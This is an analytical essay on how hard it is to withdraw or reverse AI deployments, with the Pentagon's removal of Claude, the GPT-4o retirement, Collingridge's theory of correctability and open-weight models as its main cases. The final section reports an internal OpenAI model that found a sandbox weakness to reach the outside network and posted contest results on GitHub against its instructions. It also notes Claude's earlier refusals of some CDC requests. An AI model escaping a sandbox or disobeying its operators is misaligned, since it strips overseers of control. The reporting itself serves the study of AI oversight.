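Replacing Claude at the Pentagon was easier than replacing what people had built around it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing the model itself takes minutes, and quotes a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, who called it simple. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Military Times reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of this software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

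Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm can depend on Claude without knowing it. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use by 1 August and remove it by 1 September, four weeks before the department's deadline, to leave time for paperwork. The Air Force had already taken seven weeks after the second memo to issue its own order of less than a page.

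Security certification looked like the slowest step in replacing a system. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

Certification slows repairs as well as changes of supplier. According to the court's order, Anthropic has to train a new model to update a deployed Claude, and cloud providers and the department test the new model before anyone uses it for operations. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, but a corrected Claude would have had to wait for these tests, even if everyone agreed that the old one was faulty.

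Some of the delay came from people who did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to move quickly to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them bring it back. Staff who complied sometimes returned to older methods. An official said people were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, which Claude used to do for them.

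### How long the removal took

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying all the work in Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

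MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, contradicts Michael about Maven. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had still been using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. If they were right, the department kept using Claude past Hegseth's original deadline of 27 August, but not necessarily past the final deadline of 29 September, which fell in the week they were describing. Michael had an interest in reporting a smooth transition, while most of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some no longer worked for the department. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved its main Maven workflows away from Claude and some analysts still passed Maven's data to it.

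Either way, the removal took a little over seven months, longer than the order allowed but much shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested for certification. The department had help from its suppliers. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic had offered several times to help with a move to another supplier. Much of the usual delay in certification therefore seems to come from procedure, which leaders can speed up when they care enough, although a faster review may also be less careful.

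### A contract dispute rather than a fault

The case is an imperfect test of the argument about faults and entrenchment, because poor performance was not the department's reason for removing Claude. The court's order records that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. However, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that an appeals court later counted such refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them.

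Some of the resistance also came from staff who thought Claude was the better product. One IT contractor called it "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. If the contractor was right, staff were partly resisting a loss of quality that would last as long as they used the worse model, whereas an organisation incurs a switching cost only once. Michael disagreed, saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster.

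People also had good reason to think that the ban might not last. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. An office that rebuilt its workflows in March might have had to undo the work in September, so a manager could have waited without being attached to Claude.

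The appeals court relied partly on an argument about dependence. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. That is a serious danger only if the operations cannot proceed without the model. The district court had found that Anthropic could not reach or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

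If the department had instead found a dangerous fault in Claude, the technical work and certification would have been much the same, but staff would probably have cooperated more, at least if they believed the fault was real. The case is therefore a reasonable guide to how long such work takes under pressure, but a poor one to how hard people would fight to keep a system they knew was faulty. It is also unusual because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and few organisations have to replace a system during a war.

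By contrast, Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, said that it would follow the government's direction and expected "minimal impacts", since it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The company said this within a week of the order, before it could have finished removing anything, and it had good reason to reassure its largest customer. The claim still makes sense, because a firm that already uses several models can move a task to one that its staff know and its security team has approved, although it still has prompts fitted to each model. Michael similarly said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

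### Skill loss among endoscopists

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel could evidently still do the work by hand. An organisation is worse off if its people have lost that ability, and the most direct evidence that this can happen comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate means fewer patients later develop bowel cancer or die of it. AI tools can now mark suspicious growths on screen during the examination.

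In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy. Doctors there used the tool in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

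Adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points, or one patient in 17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that included the patients' age and sex. The odds ratio was 0.69, which means the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the tool was introduced.

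If the fall is real and the tool caused it, removing the tool lowers a hospital's detection rate by more than introducing it raised the rate. Let $b$ be the detection rate before the hospital buys the tool, $w$ the rate with it, and $a$ the doctors' unassisted rate after they have got used to it. Introducing the tool raises the rate by $w-b$, and switching it off lowers the rate by $w-a$. The difference, $b-a$, results from using the tool and was 6 points in the Polish study. A hospital that switched the tool off would, at least for a time, have a lower detection rate than if it had never bought it.

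The study cannot show that the tool was the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and that the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noting that the number of colonoscopies rose sharply after the tool arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues themselves concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection.

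Other studies suggest that doctors can also learn from such tools. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which covered only six doctors, trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had learned without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". One possible explanation for the difference between beginners and experts is that a marker on the screen teaches a beginner what to look for, while an expert who already knows begins to search less carefully. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a later prospective trial, describes the evidence on either effect as scarce. The 2026 review found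 direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

These doctors still carried out every examination themselves, and the tool only helped them spot polyps. Office workers who hand over a whole task get much less practice, so they could lose more skill, though the colonoscopy studies cannot show this. The Polish centres could measure the fall only because their doctors sometimes worked without the tool. A hospital that used the tool in every examination would not find out how much skill its doctors had lost until the tool failed.

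### Sudden loss of access

Sudden interruptions show how people respond to losing a tool. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until late April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose at the same time, so output probably fell partly because people spent time restoring their access.

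The two economists' later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), complicates this result. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers did more and better work for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few firms could have built much on it. The block is therefore weak evidence of how losing access would affect a company whose programmers have worked through AI agents for a year.

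Outages of a few hours have measurable effects too. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded less stock during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news, but they may just have waited to trade until it came back. A short outage therefore shows how much people use a system, but not how hard it would be to replace, which becomes clear only when they know it isn't coming back.

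Trump's order produced a better comparison, because civilian agencies lost Claude just as the Pentagon began to phase it out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the order. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and within a week Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it didn't yet know how much of its work relied on the model. These agencies could switch Claude off in days, while the Pentagon needed seven months. Political pressure may have mattered more to the agencies than the work they lost, but they also had no war to fight and, in most cases, probably no equivalent of Maven.

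### Technical and human costs

Installing a different model is purely technical and takes very little time. Rebuilding the software around it is also technical but takes much more work, though an organisation can speed it up by paying for more programmers. AI agents also write a growing share of code, so rebuilding may come to need less work. Finding every place where a model is in use is only partly technical, because it depends on whether people kept records of what they connected to it.

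The people who run certification and contracts can shorten or renegotiate them, as the Pentagon's seven months suggest. These are also the parts an organisation can most easily prepare for, for example by getting a second model approved before it needs one.

Habits and skills are harder to change quickly, because people need time to practise. The evidence that they create dependence is also weaker. The Polish study is open to several explanations, and the Pentagon's staff acted partly from habit, but also because they had reasons to prefer Claude and could reasonably guess that the ban might end. The connections that make a system hard to remove are often also what make it useful. One Pentagon official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections more than the model, because the department's general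 AI platform did not let staff build agents or use AI in their email.

Kahn, who studies how people trust machines too much, worried that Pentagon staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes after switching to a model that made different ones. Those who knew Claude's weaknesses best, and had built the most elaborate workflows around them, had the most to relearn. An organisation that replaces a system to fix one fault may therefore miss more of the new system's faults for some months, until its staff learn where to look.

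## How users' habits and attachments make a model hard to withdraw

People can become tied to a model without any contract or certification. Some keep using it out of habit, some have fitted their work to its behavior, and some are attached to it as a companion. OpenAI encountered all three kinds of user in withdrawing GPT-4o, which it first tried to do in August 2025. The last text versions are due to end in January 2027.

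### Habit, fitted work and attachment

Habit affects the most people and is the easiest tie for a developer to break. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) says many users never tried another model because the menu of models was confusing. GPT-5 replaced most of that menu with software that decides when a question needs a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%, according to figures from Altman that Willison quotes.

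Much of that rise probably came from the software's defaults rather than users' choices. A developer who controls the default can move most habitual users without asking them to do anything, which makes habit a weak obstacle to withdrawal. Habit matters more when users have to make the change themselves, for instance by opening an account with a rival.

Losing work fitted to one model mainly affects people who use the model to earn a living and, like the freight company's clerk, have shaped their prompts around its quirks. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes one user who called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". These users mostly lose the time it takes to redo the work, so notice helps because they can try a new model while the old one still runs. Notice helps less when it is hard to tell whether the new model is as good.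 The freight company can check whether a replacement still picks the right customs codes, but a novelist who liked GPT-4o's ideas has no similar way to test a new model.

A more capable model does not replace one that a user is attached to as a companion. One user in Lai's study wrote of their companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai draws on earlier research by Jaime Banks into the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while those who thought of it as bound to the app grieved as if someone had died. Attachment probably affects fewer people than habit does, but losing the model can hurt each of them much more, particularly those who use it to cope with anxiety or loneliness. Users also become attached to models other than GPT-4o. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3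 in a San Francisco warehouse, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. When a ChatGPT account received the new model, it lost GPT-4o and seven other models, and its old conversations opened in GPT-5. OpenAI had given no notice period, and users soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit with complaints. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote there that GPT-4o would come back for Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that all paying users had it in their menu within a week. Free users did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" of any later removal.

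In late September OpenAI began testing a partial correction in which ChatGPT could pass messages that touched on sensitive or emotional subjects to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It explained that newer models now offered more of the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

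Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it for longer. The earlier API dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the last ones come from a list that OpenAI displayed in November 2026.

| Form of GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | none | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version kept in step with ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
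| API, fixed version of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, fixed versions of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

The API offered different versions of GPT-4o. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT during 2025. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024. Someone who missed the GPT-4o they had talked to in 2025 could therefore pay for API access after 17 February and still not get that version back.

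A developer can expect much less resistance to a correction that restores what users are used to than to one that takes it away. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in about a day, but permanently removing the model from ChatGPT took 190 days from the first attempt that August. The two changes were technically similar, since both changed which model answered people's messages. But the April update was only a few days old, so rolling it back returned users to a model that suited their habits and prompts. In August, those same habits and prompts gave users reasons to resist losing the model.

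### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted by 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of the posts (192) expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o and 27% (402) expressed attachment, including 93 that expressed both. More than half fitted none of the ten themes.

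The 13% overstates how many people wrote about their work. Lai's codes for practical dependence include feeling validated and understood, and bonding with the model. Only 55 posts received the code for productivity and automation, and one received the code for relying on the model to make decisions. So at least 136 of the 192 posts counted as practical for reasons closer to attachment. By this stricter count, about 4% of the posts mention work fitted to the model. People whose work had suffered may have complained elsewhere, since many would have had no reason to join a hashtag campaign.

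Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and in 14.9% of those that did not. Language of grief and betrayal was not significantly linked to mentions of a lost choice. Rights language appeared in 16 of the 31 posts (51.6%) that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but this is a small sample.

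These results fit the psychological idea of reactance, that people resist a change more strongly when someone imposes it on them. If reactance applies here, leaving GPT-4o in the menu for a few months would have prevented some of the anger. The evidence for this is modest. Complaining of a lost choice comes close to claiming a right to choose, so the two measures overlap in meaning even though Lai kept the lists of phrases separate. The program also detected at most about a sixth of the posts that human readers had judged to mention a lost choice.

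The sample is also narrow. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and the study covers one platform, one language and nine days. The study leaves out people who preferred GPT-5 and people who missed GPT-4o but didn't post about it. Its 381 accounts cannot show how many of the 700 million people then using ChatGPT each week felt the same way.

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The reasons for keeping GPT-4o were again more personal than practical. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style and the quality of its replies, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned help with particular activities such as work and study, or a history of working together. Just 2% of posts were mainly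 about moving to another model or service, as one would expect if people thought of their companion as bound to GPT-4o.

Of the 27,560 posts in which protesters made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% called for GPT-4o to return or stay. Only 1% asked for compensation or some other specific remedy. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the withdrawn model, to sort the posts. The checks on its work are unfinished, and so far one person has recoded 200 posts, only by the reasons posters gave. Small differences between categories may therefore reflect sorting errors, but the gap between personal and practical reasons is large and agrees with Lai's result.

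The strength of attachment may differ between countries. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts, mostly from X, written in the two days after GPT-5's release. Naito found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, where protest, irony and jokes were more common. Naito attributes the difference to a Japanese tendency to define the self through relationships, but the study did not test that explanation. The two groups of posters may also have differed in age or in what they used ChatGPT for. Still, a developer who predicted users' reactions from English posts alone could badly misjudge how other users would react.

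### Whether later models were less empathetic

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations on topics such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. Each had ten messages written by a clinical psychologist in the style of a real user. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini, which gave 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on empathy and five other qualities.

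Average scores for empathy were nearly the same for GPT-4o (8.73), o4-mini (8.80) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). Recognition of a crisis improved from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, but the safety of advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28 because the newer model more readily gave advice that should have come from a professional. The models differed most in the middle of conversations. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described being in distress, and GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

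The study does not show that the protesters imagined the difference. Every model scored almost 9 out of 10, so the scale may be too coarse to register a change that people notice at once. The judge was a language model using a scoring tool made by the first author's company, and nobody had yet compared its scores with human clinicians' scores. The researchers also tested the models through the API, and they used GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Their explanation is that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more.

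Someone attached to GPT-4o might not have been satisfied with the newer model even if it had scored perfectly for empathy, just as an equally kind stranger doesn't replace a lost friend. The finding is more useful for judging whether the withdrawal worked as a correction. If the scores are roughly right, the newer model was safer for people in a crisis but slightly less safe for people asking for advice.

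### Delayed correction or fair complaint

GPT-4o had known faults, and its defenders may have delayed their correction. OpenAI had acknowledged a few days before releasing GPT-5 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It nevertheless restored the model within days and kept it for another six months. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. Some users also opposed partial correction. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 21% objected to changes in the model's behaviour, mainly through rerouting, safety mechanisms and other restrictions.

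A fault like sycophancy may be especially likely to gain defenders, because people like the trait that does the harm. A lonely person may well grow fond of a chatbot that always agrees, while clinicians do not become attached to a sepsis model that misses patients. Keeman and Keeman mention one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. Training that rewards users' approval could produce this result even if the model has no wish to survive.

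Naito argues more generally that attachment shortens the period in which developers and regulators can still correct a system. This is plausible, but a two-day sample cannot show how long that period is. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months by then, so the episode also provides little evidence of how fast attachment forms.

The whole six months cannot easily be treated as a delayed safety correction, because OpenAI did not present the August removal as a safety measure. It removed seven other models at the same time, partly to get rid of the confusing menu. It also kept selling GPT-4o to developers throughout, which it probably would not have done if it had thought the model too dangerous to keep. Restoring the model therefore reversed a product decision, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so because the people who got it back were paying customers.

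The users' complaint about the August removal was also fair, as OpenAI more or less admitted. Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their workflows. Turley said that removing GPT-4o without an interim arrangement had been an oversight, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (2025). OpenAI later wrote that some subscribers had needed more time to move uses such as creative work to another model. None of GPT-4o's known faults required removing it overnight, and a writer who had worked well with it suffered a real loss even if GPT-5 was the better model.

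The second removal offers a rough test of how much notice mattered. OpenAI announced it two weeks ahead, so if people had mainly objected to the lack of warning, the protest should have been milder than in August. Instead, posting in Wu's sample peaked around 13 February. The test is only rough because two weeks is still short notice and the protesters had had six months to organise. But only 12% of the posts that made a demand asked for a fairer transition, while 42% asked for access. Longer notice would have dealt with much of the complaint about lost work, but probably little of the grief.

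Both accounts are therefore partly right, but they describe different people. Someone who had fitted their work to GPT-4o had a strong case for more time, and would have had less reason to resist after moving that work to another model. Someone attached to GPT-4o might have opposed its removal on any date, even one OpenAI had set because of a serious fault.

### Whether 0.1% of users can entrench a model

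OpenAI's figure of 0.1% could still represent many people, but the number depends on which users OpenAI counted. If it counted all users, and ChatGPT still had about 700 million a week, the figure represents roughly 700,000 people, or fewer if it was based on daily users. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the share among subscribers must then have been higher than 0.1%. For example, if one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 700,000 people would be 2% of subscribers. If OpenAI instead meant 0.1% of subscribers, the same assumption gives only 35,000 people.

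The figure also depends on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for free users and made GPT-5 the default, so the 0.1% were people who paid and chose the older model. Someone who did this once a week would be counted on only one day in seven. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many people were strongly committed to GPT-4o than of how many would have used it had it remained the default.

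In August OpenAI could not have known how small the committed group was, because almost everyone had been using GPT-4o the day before. By January it had six months of usage figures. It then removed the model on schedule, while the protest was at its height. The small group had helped to delay the withdrawal but could not prevent it, because OpenAI needed nobody's consent and most of its other users would have noticed no change.

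Organisations kept GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs for seven weeks longer than the people campaigning for it on X did, and developers who used the fixed API versions will have had it for eleven months longer by the time the last version ends. Many of these customers had presumably built software or procedures around the model. This suggests that work built around a model can delay its withdrawal for longer than users' attachment does, at least when few users are attached and the company that makes the model decides alone. Money may explain part of the difference, since developers pay for what they use. Some attached users may also have moved to other companies' apps that ran GPT-4o through the API.

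GPT-4o's 0.1% share of use is a poor guide to how much harm it could still do. People who turned to it for comfort were probably more likely than others to keep choosing it, and they were also most at risk if it missed signs of a crisis or encouraged them to depend on it. The harm from a fault can therefore become concentrated among the users least willing to give the model up, even as total use falls almost to nothing.

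## What can be undone, and what cannot

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o far faster than it could retire the model, so putting old software back is only one part of reversing a deployment. Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo both a deployment and its effects, and it depends on how fast they can do so and what it costs. It comes down to four questions:

1. Can the developer restore the earlier software?
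2. Can someone end access to the system?
3. Can someone repair the effects it has already had?
4. Will anyone with the power to reverse the deployment choose to do so?

Being able to switch off an AI system or restore an earlier version does not guarantee that every copy can be withdrawn or that the system's effects can be reversed. A developer that has published a model for download cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, even if it can restore last month's version on its own website in minutes. A hospital can switch off an AI polyp detector in an afternoon, but that does not bring back any skill its doctors lost while using it.

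Suppose a bank discovers that its model wrongly refused some loans. It might be able to review every case and make the applicants new offers, but not do so because the review costs money and the applicants don't know about the error. In a real case, many organisations were unwilling to switch from the first version of Epic's sepsis model and kept it for years after Epic had replaced it.

### Collingridge's remedy

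Collingridge preferred correctable technologies because he assumed that people will always make mistakes about them. Genus and Stirling trace this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances when scientists expose its errors. Collingridge's advice includes keeping options open. A system made of many small units is easier to change than one made of a few very large units, but it loses economies of scale. For instance, a firm that keeps two AI suppliers ready pays for testing twice and probably gets smaller discounts.

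Collingridge also wanted technologies that are insensitive to error. By this he meant that people can discover and remedy a mistaken decision quickly, and that the mistake costs little more than the right choice would have. The idea can be written as a sum:

$$L = h\,(t_d + t_r) + K + R$$

Here $L$ is the total loss from a mistaken deployment and $h$ is the harm it does each day. Someone notices the mistake after $t_d$ days, and stopping the harm takes another $t_r$ days. $K$ is the cost of applying the remedy, which Collingridge called the control cost, and $R$ is the harm that remains afterwards or the cost of repairing it.

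Withdrawing a system quickly shortens only $t_r$. Suppose a fault does £10,000 of harm a day and nobody notices it for 200 days. Cutting the time to withdraw the system from 30 days to one saves £290,000, but the fault has already done £2 million of harm by the time anyone notices it. For slow effects, a way of noticing sooner is therefore worth much more than an off switch. Where nobody can estimate $K$ in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. Renting a model by the month fits that advice better than buying the hardware to run one.

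He called a decision corrigible if people can easily correct it once it turns out to be wrong. In AI safety research, the word usually describes an AI system that does not resist correction or shutdown. A decision to use a completely obedient model can still be incorrigible, as in the insurance office that no longer has staff who can handle claims without the model. A decision can also be corrigible when the model is disobedient. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked around its restrictions, but OpenAI could still pause access because only a limited group inside the company was using it.

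Collingridge also distinguished corrigibility from controllability, which is how well, how cheaply and how soon society can influence the direction a technology takes. A developer that can fix any single error overnight has made corrigible decisions, but being able to fix errors doesn't give the public a say in whether companies should build companion chatbots.

He called one obstacle to control the "hedging circle". Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations just in case. Customers then used the extra supply, which seemed to confirm the forecast. A company could do the same if it bought AI licences for all its staff because it expected heavy use, and then pressed them to use the licences.

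Some critics say that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. He replied in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its social side. Genus and Stirling add two criticisms that are harder to answer. Small, reversible steps may be too slow for urgent problems such as climate change. Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but he did not say how to identify them or how they would gain influence over more powerful groups.

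He also wrote that learning by trial and error needs different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", which raises a further difficulty for AI. A veto over introducing a system would prevent some mistakes. But once people are using the system, they are an interest group too, and a veto over its removal would entrench it. If GPT-4o's most attached users had held that veto, OpenAI would presumably still be running the model.

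### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The following month Perplexity, an American search company, published a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and DeepSeek could not have stopped it. The same kind of retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

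OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission that is perpetual and irrevocable unless the user brings a patent lawsuit over the work. So OpenAI gave up most of the legal means of recalling the models, as well as the technical means. A stricter licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer then has to find violators and take them to court.

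| What someone wants to do | Model on the developer's servers | Weights that others have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fault | The developer changes the model for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, and each user decides whether to install it |
| End access | The developer closes the service | The developer removes the official download, but existing copies keep working |
| Filter dangerous requests | The developer checks every request | Users can leave the filter out |
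| Notice misuse | The developer can examine its logs | The developer depends on reports from others |
| Go back to an earlier version | Only the developer can do it | Anyone who kept a copy can do it |

In practice, how far a model's release can be undone depends heavily on the model's size. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at four bits each in a common compressed format, takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Willison (2026) was running a model of that size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop in November. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes in the same format, so most people who use one go through a company that hosts it. If the main hosting companies agreed to drop a faulty model of that size, its use would fall sharply, but anyone with the hardware and a strong enough motive, including well-funded criminals, could keep running it.

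Governments also have few tools for undoing the release of an open model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for advanced AI doesn't cover open models. The framework relies on developers cooperating voluntarily, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced open models from China. Even a government with full authority over the developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

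Open weights protect users from losing a model. A hospital that has tested one version can keep it as long as its hardware lasts, whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. Publishing weights therefore makes it easier for each user to go back to an old model, but harder for anyone to make all users give up a bad one. This may be a good trade when a fault harms only the person running the model, but it is a much worse one when the fault helps people attack others.

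### A posted result that others had already used

OpenAI can pause a model that runs on its own servers, but the model's output may already have reached other people. The internal model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had been working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and called the method PowerCool. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions say to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the outside network, then submitted its results on GitHub.

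OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the submission. One of them came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus found the submission, used its method and credited it. Even if OpenAI had deleted its own model that day, these entries would not have changed.

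The after-effects were harmless in this case because the contestants had learned a good method. But if the model had posted a working attack on a widely used program, or a customer's private data, closing the page would also have come too late to stop the spread. The method's spread is also unusually easy to trace, because contestants cite one another. When an AI system's advice spreads through conversations, office documents and other systems' training data, nobody keeps such a record, and the developer may not know whom to warn.

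Nobody can take back leaked information, so repair usually means adding something new. A software company can release a patch for a flaw that has become public, and a person whose password has leaked can set a new one, but someone whose medical history has leaked has no equivalent remedy. How well a leak can be repaired therefore depends more on what leaked than on how fast the developer responds.

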